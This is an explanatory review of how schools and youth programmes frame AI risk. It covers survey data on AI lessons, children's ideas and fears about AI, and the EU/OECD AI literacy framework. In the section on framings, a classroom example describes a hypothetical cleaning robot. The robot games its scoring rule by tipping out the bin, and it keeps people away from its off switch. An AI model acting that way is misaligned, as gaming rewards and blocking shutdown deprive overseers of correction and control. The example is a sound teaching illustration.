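# How school curricula and youth outreach frame AI risk, and what students take away

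## What counts as AI risk in lessons, and how effects are measured

AI literacy is the knowledge, skills and attitudes a person needs to understand, judge and use artificial intelligence. Schools teach it from kindergarten to the end of secondary school (called K-12 in the US, roughly ages 5 to 18). Outside regular classes, technology companies supply free lesson materials, charities run courses for gifted teenagers, and campaigners make videos and give talks. All of them tell young people about the dangers of AI, but they cover different ones. One pupil may learn that a speech program misunderstands some accents, while another hears that AI could end human civilisation. Risk framing is the choice of which dangers to present, and what to say about their causes and who should act.

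### From computer science to a general subject

AI entered schools as a small part of computer science. In 2017 the American computer science teachers' association gave it two sentences in its national standards. A year later the association and a society of AI researchers started AI4K12, an initiative to write guidelines for teaching AI, which soon produced a list of "five big ideas" for every pupil. The first four concern sensors, reasoning, learning from data and interaction with people (Gu and Ericson, 2025, *AI Literacy in K-12 and Higher Education*). Only the fifth, that AI can affect society for better or worse, leaves room for a lesson on risk. In 2020 Long and Magerko proposed the definition of AI literacy that most later studies cite, a set of competencies for evaluating AI critically, working with it and using it at home and at work.

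After chatbots reached the public in late 2022, teachers of every subject had to deal with them, and the term "AI literacy" came to cover more. Gu and Ericson reviewed 124 studies and found it applied both to kindergarten children playing with social robots and to undergraduates practising writing chatbot prompts. Some projects treated AI as a mechanism to understand, some as a tool to use, and others as a force in society. Their aims ranged from practical skill to critical judgement. A course can therefore be called AI literacy and hardly cover harm.

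Official definitions of AI literacy now tend to mention risk, including the US Department of Education's and the one in a joint framework from the European Union and the OECD, a policy forum of mostly wealthy countries. Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), distinguishes AI literacy from two things that public debate often confuses with it: the use of AI tools in teaching, such as chatbot tutors, and technical training for people who will build AI.

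### Four framings of the danger

In the bias framing, AI can treat people unfairly because of its data, design or use. For example, pupils might read a paragraph aloud to a speech-to-text program and count the errors. If the program makes twice as many errors for pupils with a regional or foreign accent, the teacher can ask whose voices the developers collected and what would happen if an employer used the program to screen job interviews.

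The misuse framing covers harm that people do with AI that is working as it should, including cheating, cyberattacks and deepfakes, which are AI-made images, recordings or videos of things a person never said or did. In a typical exercise, pupils work out what to do when a fake picture of a classmate goes round the school. Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) surveyed 205 students at three state schools in New South Wales for *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students*. Of these students, 82% had seen deepfakes, 18.5% had shared them and 7% had made one. Only a third felt confident that they would know what to do if they were the target.

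Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people cannot correct. Teachers can show the idea with pencil and paper. Pupils write a scoring rule that gives an imaginary cleaning robot one point for each piece of litter it drops in the bin. Someone soon notices that the robot could score without limit by tipping the bin out and starting again. The teacher then adds an off switch. The robot scores nothing while it is off, so the highest-scoring plan includes keeping people away from the switch, even though nobody wrote that into the rule.

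Catastrophic risk is harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Because this framing is defined by the size of the harm, whatever its cause, it can overlap with others. A discussion of whether AI could help a small group create a pandemic is also about misuse, and the cleaning robot's problem could be catastrophic in systems that run power grids and armies. Lessons on bias rarely cover harm on that scale, which is one reason why people who work on catastrophic risk and people who work on fairness can use "AI safety" to mean different syllabuses.

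The framings also differ in who they hold responsible. Lessons on misuse place much of the responsibility on pupils, who are told not to cheat or share harmful images, while lessons on bias place it on developers and the institutions that buy their products. Pupils can do little immediately about loss of control or catastrophe, so lessons on these tend to end with a political demand or career advice. Many of the topics schools teach don't fit neatly into any of the four framings, including privacy, wrong answers, job losses, energy use, and the worry that pupils who rely on chatbots stop thinking for themselves.

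### Two meanings of control

Teachers and researchers use the word "control" in two senses that are easy to confuse. In the everyday sense, a person stays in charge of a tool, as when a student checks a chatbot's answer against the textbook, rejects half of it and asks again. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, a 2026 study, examined this skill by looking at whether students judged a chatbot's answer to be adequate during a science task and whether they decided to ask a follow-up question.

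The other meaning of AI risk concerns whether people can still switch a system off, retrain it or overrule it when it does something they did not intend. The imaginary robot fails this test without malice or any wish to survive, because its scoring rule alone makes the switch an obstacle. Good user habits do not solve this problem.

In a curriculum, "Keep a human in control" is sound advice about homework, but as an answer to the risk of losing control of AI, it assumes that human correction will work, which is the point in dispute. Similarly, when pupils agree in a survey that people should stay in control of AI, they may be thinking about essays or about the future of humanity.

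### How many students get such lessons

The best-known American figure comes from the School Pulse Panel, a monthly federal survey of public schools. In December 2024, 14% of school leaders said their school taught ethical AI use to all students, 29% said it taught some students, and 44% said it taught none, according to Child Trends' *Most Schools Don’t Teach AI Ethics to All Students*. *More than Half of Public School Leaders* (2025), a release from NCES, the statistics agency that runs the survey, reports that 72% of high schools taught at least some students about AI, against 32% of elementary schools. NCES had answers from 1,490 schools and labels the data experimental.

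More recent numbers are much higher, at least in surveys of adults. *Are AI Literacy Lessons Now the Norm?* (Langreo, 2026) reports a survey of 499 teachers, principals and district leaders conducted in December 2025 and January 2026. Nearly 8 in 10 said that high school students in their district were getting lessons on what AI is and how to use it responsibly. The share was 73% for grades 6 to 8 and only 8% for the years up to third grade.

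For Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), pollsters interviewed 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17 between late April and mid-May 2026. Just 30% said a teacher had ever discussed in class how to use AI safely, and 27% recalled any discussion of what AI is or how it works.

Both results can be right. An educator answering for a whole district can truthfully say yes if one optional course covers the topic, while a student reports only on lessons they attended and remember. The educators' figure is closer to the share of places where such lessons exist, and the teenagers' figure is closer to the share of students those lessons have reached. The jump from the 2024 federal figures to "nearly 8 in 10" does not measure growth, because both the respondents and the questions changed.

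School rules on AI have spread faster than lessons about it. In a Gallup survey in early 2026, nearly three-quarters of school students said their school had rules on AI for schoolwork, up from 51% a year earlier (Education Week, 2026). Rules were also the AI topic that teenagers in the Common Sense Media survey most often remembered from class (44%), but 35% did not know or understand their school's rules.

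England looks similar. In December 2025, the Department for Education's *School and college voice* survey found that 50% of secondary teachers and 31% of primary teachers had discussed the benefits and risks of generative AI with pupils. More secondary teachers (61%) had explained the risk of plagiarism. Over half of primary teachers had done nothing on AI in their lessons.

The widest international figure comes from PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, which involved 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies in 2025 (OECD, 2026). Across OECD countries, about six in ten students said they had been asked in lessons to judge the quality of AI-generated information, with national shares ranging from 31% to over 80%. Poorer students reported this less often, according to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*.

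These surveys asked about "ethical", "responsible" or "safe" use, about "benefits and risks" or about the quality of information. None singled out bias, loss of control or catastrophe, so the answers don't show how many students hear about any of these. Stanford HAI notes that there is little standardised data even on which schools offer AI courses. The survey figures also don't show how much time is spent on the harms. Benjamin Riley, who runs a think tank on how generative AI works, complains in Langreo's article that AI literacy efforts often give the downsides only "a perfunctory nod".

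### What each kind of evidence can show

Providers most often publish measures of reach, such as lessons downloaded, teachers trained and videos watched. These figures give an upper limit on a programme's influence but don't measure its actual influence. Satisfaction scores show whether participants enjoyed the course, which matters for running it again, but students can enjoy a workshop without changing their beliefs.

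In a before-and-after survey, the same people answer the same questions before and after a lesson. The Australian study by Bergh and colleagues comes close to this design and shows what can go wrong with it. Students completed questionnaires before and after a day of workshops from a programme called Day of AI Australia. Their self-rated knowledge of AI rose moderately, and the share who recognised that Netflix uses AI rose from 38.5% to 65.6%. Interest in AI careers rose only a little. The only change in worry, about AI's effect on jobs, was tiny and barely reached statistical significance. With fifteen attitude and knowledge items tested, chance alone could easily produce one such result.

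The questionnaires were anonymous, so the researchers could not match each student's answers before and after. They had 205 responses before and 163 after, because 35 students handed nothing in and the team discarded seven more who had given the same answer throughout. In the worst case, which is unlikely, none of these 42 students would have recognised AI in the apps. The Netflix figure would then be 52%, still a clear gain, but the TikTok figure, which rose from 83% to 96% among those who answered, would instead fall to 76%. The Netflix gain is therefore more secure than the TikTok gain. Programme staff collected the forms on the day, and two of the five authors list the programme as an affiliation, so some students may also have given the answers they thought were welcome.

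Self-ratings can mislead because a lesson can raise confidence without raising ability. *Fluency Without Evidence* (2026) tracked students at one institution over a semester and found changes only in self-reported outcomes, not in the three objectively scored items. With samples of 11 to 20 people, the study could easily have missed a real gain, so it gives reason for caution about self-ratings but doesn't prove that the students learned nothing.

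A comparison group of similar people who did not get the lesson gives an estimate of what would have happened without it. Students also change because they read the news, get older and talk to friends, and a before-and-after survey alone cannot separate those changes from the programme's effect. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* used a comparison group and observed what students did with a chatbot instead of asking how skilled they felt. Its workshop improved how they used the chatbot. But students were assigned by class timetable rather than at random, and the paper acknowledges that the groups may have differed in science ability. The study also covered only one school and tested students just two days after the workshop.

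Assigning places by lottery matters most when people volunteer. Self-selection is the bias that arises when those who take part were already inclined towards the outcome, and it can make a course look effective when it isn't. Suppose 1,000 teenagers hear about a summer course on AI risk. Eighty already want to work on the subject, and 40 of them sign up, along with 20 of the other 920. Suppose also that the course has no effect. Two years later, half of the keen teenagers and 5% of the rest are studying something relevant, whether or not they attended. That is 21 of the 60 participants (35%) and 65 of the 940 who didn't attend (7%). The organisers could truthfully report that participants were five times as likely to be studying something relevant, even though the course made no difference.

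If the organisers had chosen 30 of the 60 applicants by lot and turned the others away, both groups would on average have come out at 35%, showing no effect. Comparing accepted with rejected applicants doesn't solve the problem if the organisers picked the most promising ones, because promise also predicts careers. Compulsory lessons for whole classes largely avoid the problem, although keen teachers and well-funded schools still tend to adopt a new subject first.

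PISA data include a real example of the same problem. Frequent AI users who had practised judging AI-generated information at school scored slightly higher in science than other students. But such practice is also more common among students from better-off homes. After the OECD accounted for social background, the practice was no longer associated with higher scores on average. The OECD also cautions that its data cannot establish cause.

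Long follow-ups are the only way to learn whether a belief lasts or a stated interest leads to a degree or a job. They are expensive, and the participants who still respond after five years are likely to be those who stayed attached to the programme. A follow-up also needs a comparison group more than a same-day survey does, because five years of news about AI could also have changed participants' views.

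## What children think AI is and what they fear from it

Most children have some idea of AI before a teacher raises the subject. Lazarová and Zikl surveyed 2,209 Czech pupils aged 9 to 12 in May 2024 for *Artificial Intelligence in the Everyday Life of Younger School-Age Children*. AI had no fixed place in Czech primary teaching, yet 88.8% had heard the term. Researchers study these ideas with interviews, drawings, quizzes and open questions, and the same class can answer each quite differently. Much of this work is about anthropomorphism, or describing a machine as if it had human thoughts, feelings or intentions.

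### Young children and talking devices

In an early study, *Hey Google is it OK if I eat you?* (2017), Druga, Breazeal and colleagues let 26 children aged 3 to 10 play with two smart speakers (Amazon's Alexa and Google Home), the small toy robot Cozmo and a chatbot called Julie. After each session, the children played a game in which they saw two monsters with different beliefs about the device and put a sticker near the one they agreed with. Most children found the devices friendly and truthful. The three- and four-year-olds were divided on whether the devices were smarter than them. Many of the children aged 6 to 10 thought the devices were smarter, often because they had access to so much information. One seven-year-old tested this by asking about sloths, which she knew a lot about, and rated Google above Alexa because only Google had an answer.

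A typical group had only four or five children, so one child could move a result by 20 percentage points. The study is therefore more useful for what the children said and did than for its percentages. The youngest asked Alexa its age and favourite colour. Older children tested what the devices could do and asked questions such as "Do you have a phone inside you?" Two children said Cozmo had feelings because it could move its eyes like a person.

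In *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings*, Andries and Robertson (2023) studied Scottish children aged 6 to 11 through questionnaires and interviews. Most overestimated how intelligent voice assistants were. They were less sure whether the assistants had feelings or a will of their own, but still thought it was wrong to be rude to them. In earlier research that Andries and Robertson review, children treated such devices as reliable sources of information by the age of seven. The children knew the devices were not alive and could not breathe, but thought they were intelligent and could form friendships. Some researchers suspect that children are forming a new category between person and object.

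In *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found a similar mixture of beliefs among 37 American children aged 6 to 10, nearly three-quarters of them from families earning over $100,000 a year. The researchers introduced a "SmartBot" that could write and make pictures, and a human teacher who could do the same. Almost all the children (95%) said the SmartBot was not alive, but about half said it could think for itself (49%), make decisions (49%) or choose to do things (51%). Only 22% said it had feelings, and 22% said it always gave correct information.

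The children's answers about the teacher, Ms. Shelby, make these figures harder to interpret. Asked whether she was alive, had feelings, had friends and could feel offended, the children said yes only 54% of the time, though an adult would say yes to all four questions about almost any person. On the questions about thinking, deciding, choosing and being correct, they said yes 46% of the time for her and 43% for the SmartBot. Some children evidently understood the questions differently from adults, perhaps because Ms. Shelby was a character in a game. Half the children said AI could think for itself, but that may reflect the wording of the question as much as their view of AI.

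Estimates of how many children believe AI has feelings vary with the setting. In *Tinker Tales* (2026), a study of a storytelling system that children operate partly by handling objects, 40% of the children said that AI could feel happy or sad, and 30% called it a friend. Both percentages are multiples of ten, which suggests that the group was very small. *Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which children aged 5 to 12 saw generative AI, which produces text and pictures, more as a tool for making things than as something with emotions. The literature review in *Do You Trust It... or Check It?* (2026) concludes that children may understand AI as a tool, an assistant or a partner, depending on the task and on how the system presents itself.

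### What 9- to 13-year-olds say AI is

By the later years of primary school, children can write their own definitions of AI. In *Finnish 5th and 6th graders' misconceptions about Artificial Intelligence*, Mertala and Fagerlund (2023) analysed 195 pupils' answers to five open questions. The pupils, whose ages they give as 12 to 13, answered in spring 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. The researchers avoided hints because a question such as "how could one teach a computer?" would reveal to children that computers can learn.

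The most common misconception, held by 35 pupils (18%), was that AI is human-like, for example that it can think, has emotions or is a life form. Another 12 (6%) wrongly described AI as a machine with knowledge or intelligence that people had installed in advance. To the researchers' surprise, ten pupils (5%) did not connect AI with technology at all, and thought it meant making quick decisions or pretending to know something. The Finnish word for AI, *tekoäly*, probably contributed, since its first half can mean "artificial" or "an act". Another 32 pupils (16%) could not say what AI means or how it works.

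An earlier paper on the same survey, *Finnish 5th and 6th grade students' pre-instructional conceptions of artificial intelligence (AI)* (Mertala, Fagerlund and Calderon, 2022), reported that pupils hardly ever mentioned the data used to train AI. It also said that pupils "often" described AI as human-like, but the later count found that fewer than one in five did. Few pupils were confident in their answers, and only 18% rated their knowledge of AI as good. Mertala and Fagerlund infer that most of the misconceptions are shallow and should be fairly easy to correct, though their survey did not test this.

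The idea of AI as a robot is more common, but how often children express it depends heavily on the task. For *What Do Children Think About AI?*, Kasinidou, Kleanthous and Otterbacher (2026) asked 233 Cypriot pupils aged 9 to 12 to define AI, draw it and pick it out from eight pictures. Robots appeared in 50 definitions (21%) and 77 drawings (33%), so at least 27 children drew a robot without mentioning one in their definition. When shown the pictures, 199 pupils (85%) chose the robot. Only 11 pupils (5%) defined AI as something that thinks or acts like a human, while 68 (29%) wrote that they did not know what it was. Only seven of the 180 invited schools took part, so the sample may not represent Cyprus well.

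Only a minority of children this age seem to believe that AI knows everything. In the Czech survey, 63.1% of pupils said AI can make mistakes, 15.3% said it cannot and the rest did not know. The 15.3% is close to the 22% of younger American children who thought the SmartBot was always correct. Few children seem to imagine a person inside the device. Neither the Finnish nor the Cypriot researchers needed a category for that idea, and the closest match is the "robot in a computer" that some Czech children described in group discussions.

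These ideas do not change consistently with age. Andries and Robertson review research in which older children were less likely to attribute feelings and social qualities to voice assistants, but Langer and colleagues found no significant link with age in their small sample. Findings also conflict on whether children think the devices are smarter than they are. In the 2017 study, those who thought so were mostly older, whereas Kasinidou and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Williams, Park and Breazeal in which younger children were more likely to think so. In Cyprus, 42% of fourth-graders said they did not know what AI was, against 24% of sixth-graders, but the sixth-graders were more likely to draw a robot (38% against 22%). Children may therefore come to associate AI with robots as they learn the term. Dangol and colleagues also cite research in which older children did not always have a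 better understanding of how AI works than younger ones.

### Where the ideas come from

When Lazarová and Zikl asked pupils where they had come across the term AI, 63% mentioned the internet, 39.5% school or a teacher, 32% television or radio, 21% family and 21% friends. The pupils may have got their ideas about what AI is from somewhere other than where they came across the term. Films were not a separate category.

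The evidence that films cause fear comes from much smaller groups. In three Czech pilot discussions with 17 children aged 10 and 11, some mentioned videos, series or films about a dangerous or evil AI. One Finnish pupil gave Jarvis, the AI assistant in Marvel's films, as an example of AI. Another predicted that AI "will destroy the world", and Mertala and Fagerlund suspect that films also influenced this prediction. But they acknowledge that their data show little about where misconceptions start.

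Children also get ideas about AI from their own devices. If a child asks Apple's assistant Siri whether it is a robot, it may answer that virtual assistants have feelings too. Mertala and Fagerlund think this joke could mislead children. When the Cypriot pupils gave examples of AI, they mostly named things they were likely to use or see every day, including chatbots (42 pupils), social media (33) and search engines (29). Using AI can also correct a mistaken belief. Some children in the Czech discussions had concluded that AI makes mistakes after chatbots gave them wrong or confusing answers.

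### The dangers children name

The Czech survey has the most useful figures on fear because a large number of children gave their own reasons. Of the pupils surveyed, 76.3% (1,685) said AI could be dangerous, and they were then asked an open question about why. The table below shows how Lazarová and Zikl sorted the answers. Its last column shows each figure recalculated as a share of everyone surveyed.

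| Reason given | Pupils | Share of those who said AI could be dangerous | Share of all pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, such as "robot" | 600 | 35.6% | 27.2% |
| Misuse by people (hacking, fraud, bullying) | 255 | 15.1% | 11.5% |
| Loss of control or takeover | 216 | 12.8% | 9.8% |
| Privacy, identity or surveillance | 201 | 11.9% | 9.1% |
| Could not say | 194 | 11.5% | 8.8% |
| Technical failure or damaged devices | 57 | 3.4% | 2.6% |
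| Weapons, war or killing | 51 | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Errors and bad advice | 37 | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| Job loss | 23 | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Addiction, laziness or weaker thinking | 20 | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Lies and disinformation | 15 | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Other | 16 | 0.9% | 0.7% |

Nearly half of the pupils who called AI dangerous could not name a concrete danger. Among those who could, about a quarter mentioned machines taking over, and slightly more mentioned misuse. The true figure for takeover may be higher, because the researchers counted one-word answers such as "robot" as vague. Boys mentioned takeover more than twice as often as girls (17.8% against 8.1%), while girls mentioned privacy more often than boys (15.3% against 8.4%).

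Only 23 pupils gave job loss, a common topic in adult debate about AI, as their reason. Lazarová and Zikl mention a case study in which children who had just had lessons on AI did worry about jobs, along with privacy and the speed of development. They may have got the idea from the lessons or from older relatives at home. The table has no row for cheating or unfair treatment, so hardly any pupils can have given either as a clear reason. Cheating may not have seemed like a "danger" to them. These children had apparently not thought of bias on their own, although it is a standard topic in AI lessons.

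The 76.3% figure needs some caution. No pupil in the data answered "I don't know" on whether AI could be dangerous, and Lazarová and Zikl take this as a sign of clear opinions. But over a fifth of the same pupils chose "I don't know" on whether AI makes mistakes, and many of those who called it dangerous could not explain why. The form may not have offered "I don't know" on the question about danger, in which case some of the pupils who said yes were guessing.

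The Czech question also raised the idea of danger before the children named any. In Cyprus, where the researchers asked only what AI was, few pupils mentioned a threat. One wrote that AI was "developing into terrorism", and another that it controls what people do and wear. The Czech figures are therefore a good guide to which dangers children think of when prompted, but not to how often they worry about AI day to day.

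### Self-rated skill and worries about schoolwork

In *Artificial Intelligence Competence of K-12 Students Shapes Their AI Risk Perception*, Heilala, Sikström and colleagues (2025) surveyed 163 older students at one Finnish upper secondary school. The students ticked which of 14 concerns they had about using AI for school assignments, and rated their own AI skills by scoring four statements from one to five. The list of concerns did not include job loss or AI takeover, so the study does not show whether these students feared either.

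Students who rated their skills lower were more likely to tick nearly every concern. They were especially likely to worry about becoming less creative, thinking less critically, learning less, misusing AI by accident or getting addicted to it. Heilala and colleagues report that students who rated themselves higher focused more on bias, inaccuracy and cheating.

The finding about students who rated their skill higher comes from an analysis of which concerns students ticked together. The 14 concerns make 91 possible pairs, and a pair counted for a student who ticked both concerns in it. The researchers gave each pair less weight the more pairs a student had, so that students who ticked many boxes would not dominate. A student with three ticks has three pairs, each weighted 0.58, while a student with six ticks has 15 pairs, each weighted 0.26. The researchers then estimated how each pair's weight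 changed with self-rated skill, after allowing for gender and year group. As self-rated skill increased, the weight rose most for the pair of bias and cheating and fell most for the pair of reduced creativity and reduced critical thinking.

This method measures relative emphasis. In the raw counts, worries about accuracy were more common in the lower-rated group, but higher-rated students ticked fewer boxes, so each pair they ticked carried more weight. The paper lists the strongest links without margins of error, which matters with 91 pairs and only 163 students.

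Two of the labels are easy to misread. The "cheating" item was about teachers possibly considering the use of AI to be cheating, so a student who ticked it may have feared being accused without being worried about cheating itself. "Lower competence" means lower relative to the other students. Skill scores could range from 4 to 20 and the median was 17, so a student who gave herself four out of five on every statement scored 16 and was placed in the lower group.

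The researchers questioned each student only once, so they can't tell whether lessons on AI would shift students' worries from their own learning to flaws in the technology. Students' worries could also affect how they rate their skills. A student who fears that AI will make her less creative may avoid it, get little practice and then rate her skills as low. General confidence could explain the pattern too, since a confident student may both rate her skills highly and worry less about her learning.

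Even if self-rated skill were shown to affect risk perception, that would not show that lessons do. Students rated themselves on four statements about using AI tools, making everyday life easier with them, learning with them and searching for information, so a student could get the top score without knowing what training data is. The school was also in the middle of a two-year project on AI and had introduced students to the subject in counselling sessions, and the study had no comparison group from a school without such a project. Heilala and colleagues' title describes competence as "shaping" risk perception, but they acknowledge that their design does not allow causal conclusions.

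### Which beliefs are errors

Some of the beliefs in these studies are wrong. AI does not need a robot body, it makes mistakes, and it is not a human habit of deciding quickly. The Finnish pupils who wrote about pre-installed knowledge were partly right, because a chatbot does most of its learning before anyone uses it, but they were wrong to think that AI does not learn at all.

Children's claims about AI's intelligence are harder to mark right or wrong. A child who thought a 2017 smart speaker was smarter than she was had overestimated it, but a ten-year-old who says a current chatbot answers school questions better than she can is usually right. Mertala and Fagerlund count "robots can think" as a misconception, arguing that chatbots predict the next word and so function differently from a human brain. This is a good reason to deny that AI thinks the way people do. Whether some of what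 it does counts as thinking depends on what the word means, and philosophers disagree about that.

They also disagree about whether an AI system could ever have feelings. A teacher can correct the children who inferred feelings from Cozmo's moving eyes without settling that question. Engineers designed the eyes to look expressive, so they would look that way whether or not the robot felt anything. Lessons that discourage human-like language about AI have good reason to make this point, but less reason to tell pupils that no machine could ever feel.

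AI takeover is the most disputed fear. Mertala and Fagerlund treat one pupil's written claim that AI will destroy the world as a misconception that may come from popular culture. Lazarová and Zikl contrast "realistic risks" such as privacy with "narratives taken from fiction", including AI taking control. But many researchers take the possibility seriously. Andries and Robertson, writing in April 2023, noted that several thousand researchers had signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems and warning that nobody could reliably control them. They added that other commentators thought AI companies were exaggerating what their products could do.

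The pupil was wrong to treat the outcome as certain, but appearing in films does not make an idea false. Films do often get the cause wrong. Their robots tend to turn on people out of hatred or ambition, whereas the cleaning robot in the classroom exercise went wrong only because its scoring rule was badly written. Researchers who evaluate lessons have to decide whether to count the certainty, the supposed motive or the fear itself as the error. If they mark every fear of takeover as a misconception, a lesson that makes pupils less worried will look like a success even if it has taught them nothing about whether people can keep control of AI.

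## The European Union and OECD framework for AI literacy

In June 2026 the European Commission and the OECD published a joint framework for what primary and secondary pupils should know about AI and be able to do with it. Countries do not have to adopt it, but ministries and publishers can use it to plan lessons, and it informs the 2029 PISA tests. The framework covers bias, misinformation, privacy and energy use, but not loss of control or catastrophic risk.

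### How the framework was made

The two organisations launched a draft online on 22 May 2025, and about 1,000 people attended, according to the European Commission's *Empowering learners for the age of AI* (2025). They collected comments until the end of October. More than 2,000 people from over 100 countries responded, along with education ministries from eleven EU countries. PISA's governing board approved the text on 8 April 2026, and the final version came out on 18 June.

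CodeAI (until recently Code.org), an American non-profit whose donors include large technology companies, managed the project and the drafting. The German edition, the OECD and European Union's *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), also credits a group of expert advisers. Most came from universities, public bodies and education charities. One, from the computer maker Lenovo, left in March 2025. The listed affiliations include no organisation devoted to AI safety, which may be one reason the framework does not mention loss of control.

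The people who commented on the draft were a broader group, though mostly from education. Teachers sent 41% of the survey responses, young people 3% and parents 1%. *From Draft to Dialogue*, an interim report from the AILit Framework, reports that 84% of respondents said the draft met a real need and 81% said they were likely to adopt it. People who comment on an AI literacy framework are probably more interested in the subject than the average teacher.

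Reviewers also criticised the draft for giving too positive a picture of AI's role in pupils' lives. They asked for a healthy scepticism, more help for pupils in questioning how companies design AI systems, and more about environmental harm and chatbots that manipulate their users. The OECD and European Union sorted the feedback into five themes, none of which was loss of control. Some reviewers may have raised it, but not enough for the drafting team to report it.

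The final version addresses part of the complaint. Rowe (2026), in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, an article for the launch, points to a stronger emphasis on well-being and on the choice not to use AI at all. But the revision dealt only with scepticism about using AI, not with concern about what AI systems might do by themselves.

### Four domains and 19 competences

A competence is something a pupil should be able to do, such as deciding whether to accept, revise or reject an AI system's answer. The draft framework had 22 competences, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *AILit Framework*. The final version has 19, grouped into four domains. The table gives one activity for each domain, taken from the English edition, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (OECD and European Union, 2026).

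| Domain | Competences | What pupils learn to do | Example of an activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engage with AI | 7 | Recognise AI, check its output and judge its effects | Check AI-generated restaurant tips for a tourist against other sources |
| Create with AI | 4 | Develop their own ideas with AI and respect other people's work | Think of ideas alone, then compare them with AI-generated ones |
| Manage AI | 4 | Decide which parts of a task to give to AI | Walk to a corner of the room marked "AI Only", "AI-Supported", "Human Only" or "Not Sure" for each everyday task |
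| Shape AI | 4 | Examine, test and improve AI systems | Design a tool that warns people with asthma about local health risks |

Every competence has a basic, an intermediate and an advanced level, and each level has a classroom activity, for a total of 57 activities. The levels do not correspond to ages, because a 15-year-old may be new to the subject. Some activities need no computer.

The competences draw on seven skills, six attitudes and 17 short statements of what pupils should know. Each competence comes with a list of the statements it draws on. These lists help show which risks reach the classroom and which appear only in the framework.

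### The risks it covers

The framework covers bias in the most detail. Pupils should know that every AI system has biases, some of which reflect prejudices in the training data or the design. People can make these biases stronger or weaker, by accident or on purpose, when they build, test or use a system. Another statement covers the human work behind AI, such as labelling data and screening out harmful material, and the unequal conditions in which people do it.

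The framework's main point about misinformation is that generative AI produces such polished text and pictures that people struggle to tell fact from fiction, which raises the risk of both honest mistakes and deliberate deception. In one activity, the teacher presents several AI-generated interpretations of a historical event, and pupils check them against primary or secondary sources before arguing for the one they would put in a report. In another, pupils study how social media recommendations affected public understanding of an issue and discuss how this might influence people's votes.

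Pupils also learn that training data may include private information gathered without consent, and that AI systems can collect more while people use them. In the privacy activity, the class considers a shopping tool that uses people's browsing history to offer them discounts on products they have viewed. Pupils weigh the money saved against the loss of privacy, first in the short term and then in the long term.

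The framework devotes one statement and one competence to AI's use of energy, water and raw materials. Beginners list the classroom devices that need charging or cooling. At the next level, pupils explain how the energy used to train a large model compares with a household's use. Advanced pupils research the effects of data centres on different communities and look for policies that would reduce the damage. For balance, the statement adds that AI's long-term effect on the environment depends on how people use it.

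None of the framework's numbered statements covers AI companions, which are chatbots built for personal conversation. The main warning about them is in the introduction, where the OECD and European Union cite a survey finding that 72% of American teenagers had used one. The risks they list are unsuitable content, harmful advice and a possible decline in contact with other people. In a related activity, one of the most practical in the framework, pupils search screenshots of chatbots and apps for features that might keep people hooked, such as "streak" counts, character names and replies that agree too readily.

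The framework devotes one competence to copyright but covers pupils' misuse of AI only briefly. It mentions cyberbullying and deepfakes in the description of one skill, as things to avoid. None of its 57 activities deals with a fake picture of a classmate, although many pupils are likely to come across one.

According to the statement on auditing and regulation, people should understand, check and regulate AI systems so that the systems do as much good and as little harm as possible. Only the competence about improving AI systems for human well-being draws on this statement. Its activities are the asthma tool, a program that predicts demand for library books, and small improvements to AI tools for the classroom. Pupils never look at an AI law, an audit or a regulator, and they meet public policy mainly in the lesson on data centres. A pupil could therefore complete all 57 activities thinking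 that careful users and well-meaning designers are the ones responsible for AI.

Two further statements could have led to lessons on loss of control. One is that people sometimes find it difficult or impossible to explain how an AI system reached its result. The sources for this statement include the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science for governments that also discusses loss of control. It is the only one of the 17 statements not linked to any competence, although an activity on climate forecasts does raise the problem of transparency. The other statement is about reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, guided by rewards. A machine trained this way could learn to tip out the litter bin and start again. The only competence linked to this statement is about data, and its activities cover recycling, grouping animals and choosing a class pet.

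These links are not fully reliable. The competence on copyright has exactly the same list of knowledge, skills and attitudes as the competence on making prototypes, which looks like a copying error. But the activities support the same conclusion.

The framework's 61 pages do not mention human extinction, any other catastrophic harm, or AI systems that people cannot correct or switch off. In the nearest passages, which concern smaller problems, pupils are expected to adapt when AI systems behave unpredictably and to keep control of how they use AI. In one activity, they watch short videos of self-driving cars and discuss when human judgement should override the algorithm, which is a good question about authority but assumes that the override works.

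### Two activities in detail

The facial recognition activity is at the intermediate level of the competence on bias. At the basic level, pupils look at the kinds of data someone could collect about a person, such as height or favourite colour, and use what they know about each other to say what such data leave out. At the intermediate level, they explore how and why facial recognition works better for some groups than for others, then discuss what could happen when people use it to make decisions in everyday life.

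The framework gives no further instructions, so the teacher has to supply the facts. One obvious choice is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which the framework cites in its statement on bias. *Gender Shades* tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The worst result was one program's 34.7% error rate for darker-skinned women, while no program misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Existing collections of test photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces, so a program could score well overall and still misclassify many people.

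A careful teacher would add that guessing gender is a different task from recognising an individual. The discussion could then turn to a shop or police force that relies on a false match. Pupils might also ask whether equal accuracy would solve the problem, since a program that recognised everyone perfectly would treat all groups alike but also make it easier to track everyone in a city. The instructions allow for this question but don't include it. At the advanced level, pupils move from faulty programs to the institutions behind them, and examine how those institutions' choices about AI can benefit some groups and harm others.

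In the second activity, the teacher introduces common phrases such as "AI thinks" and "AI understands", and pupils pick out the misleading ones and say why. They then write more accurate versions in words that suit their age. For example, a pupil might replace "The chatbot understands that I'm sad" with "The chatbot wrote a comforting reply because it learned from many conversations in which people reply that way". Finally, pupils reflect on how such phrases affect their ideas of what AI can do.

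Intermediate pupils choose a myth common among their friends, such as the idea that AI is always right, and make a poster, video or podcast to correct it. Advanced pupils compare the design choices that make AI tools seem friendly or intelligent, and practise explaining how the tools work without describing them in human terms.

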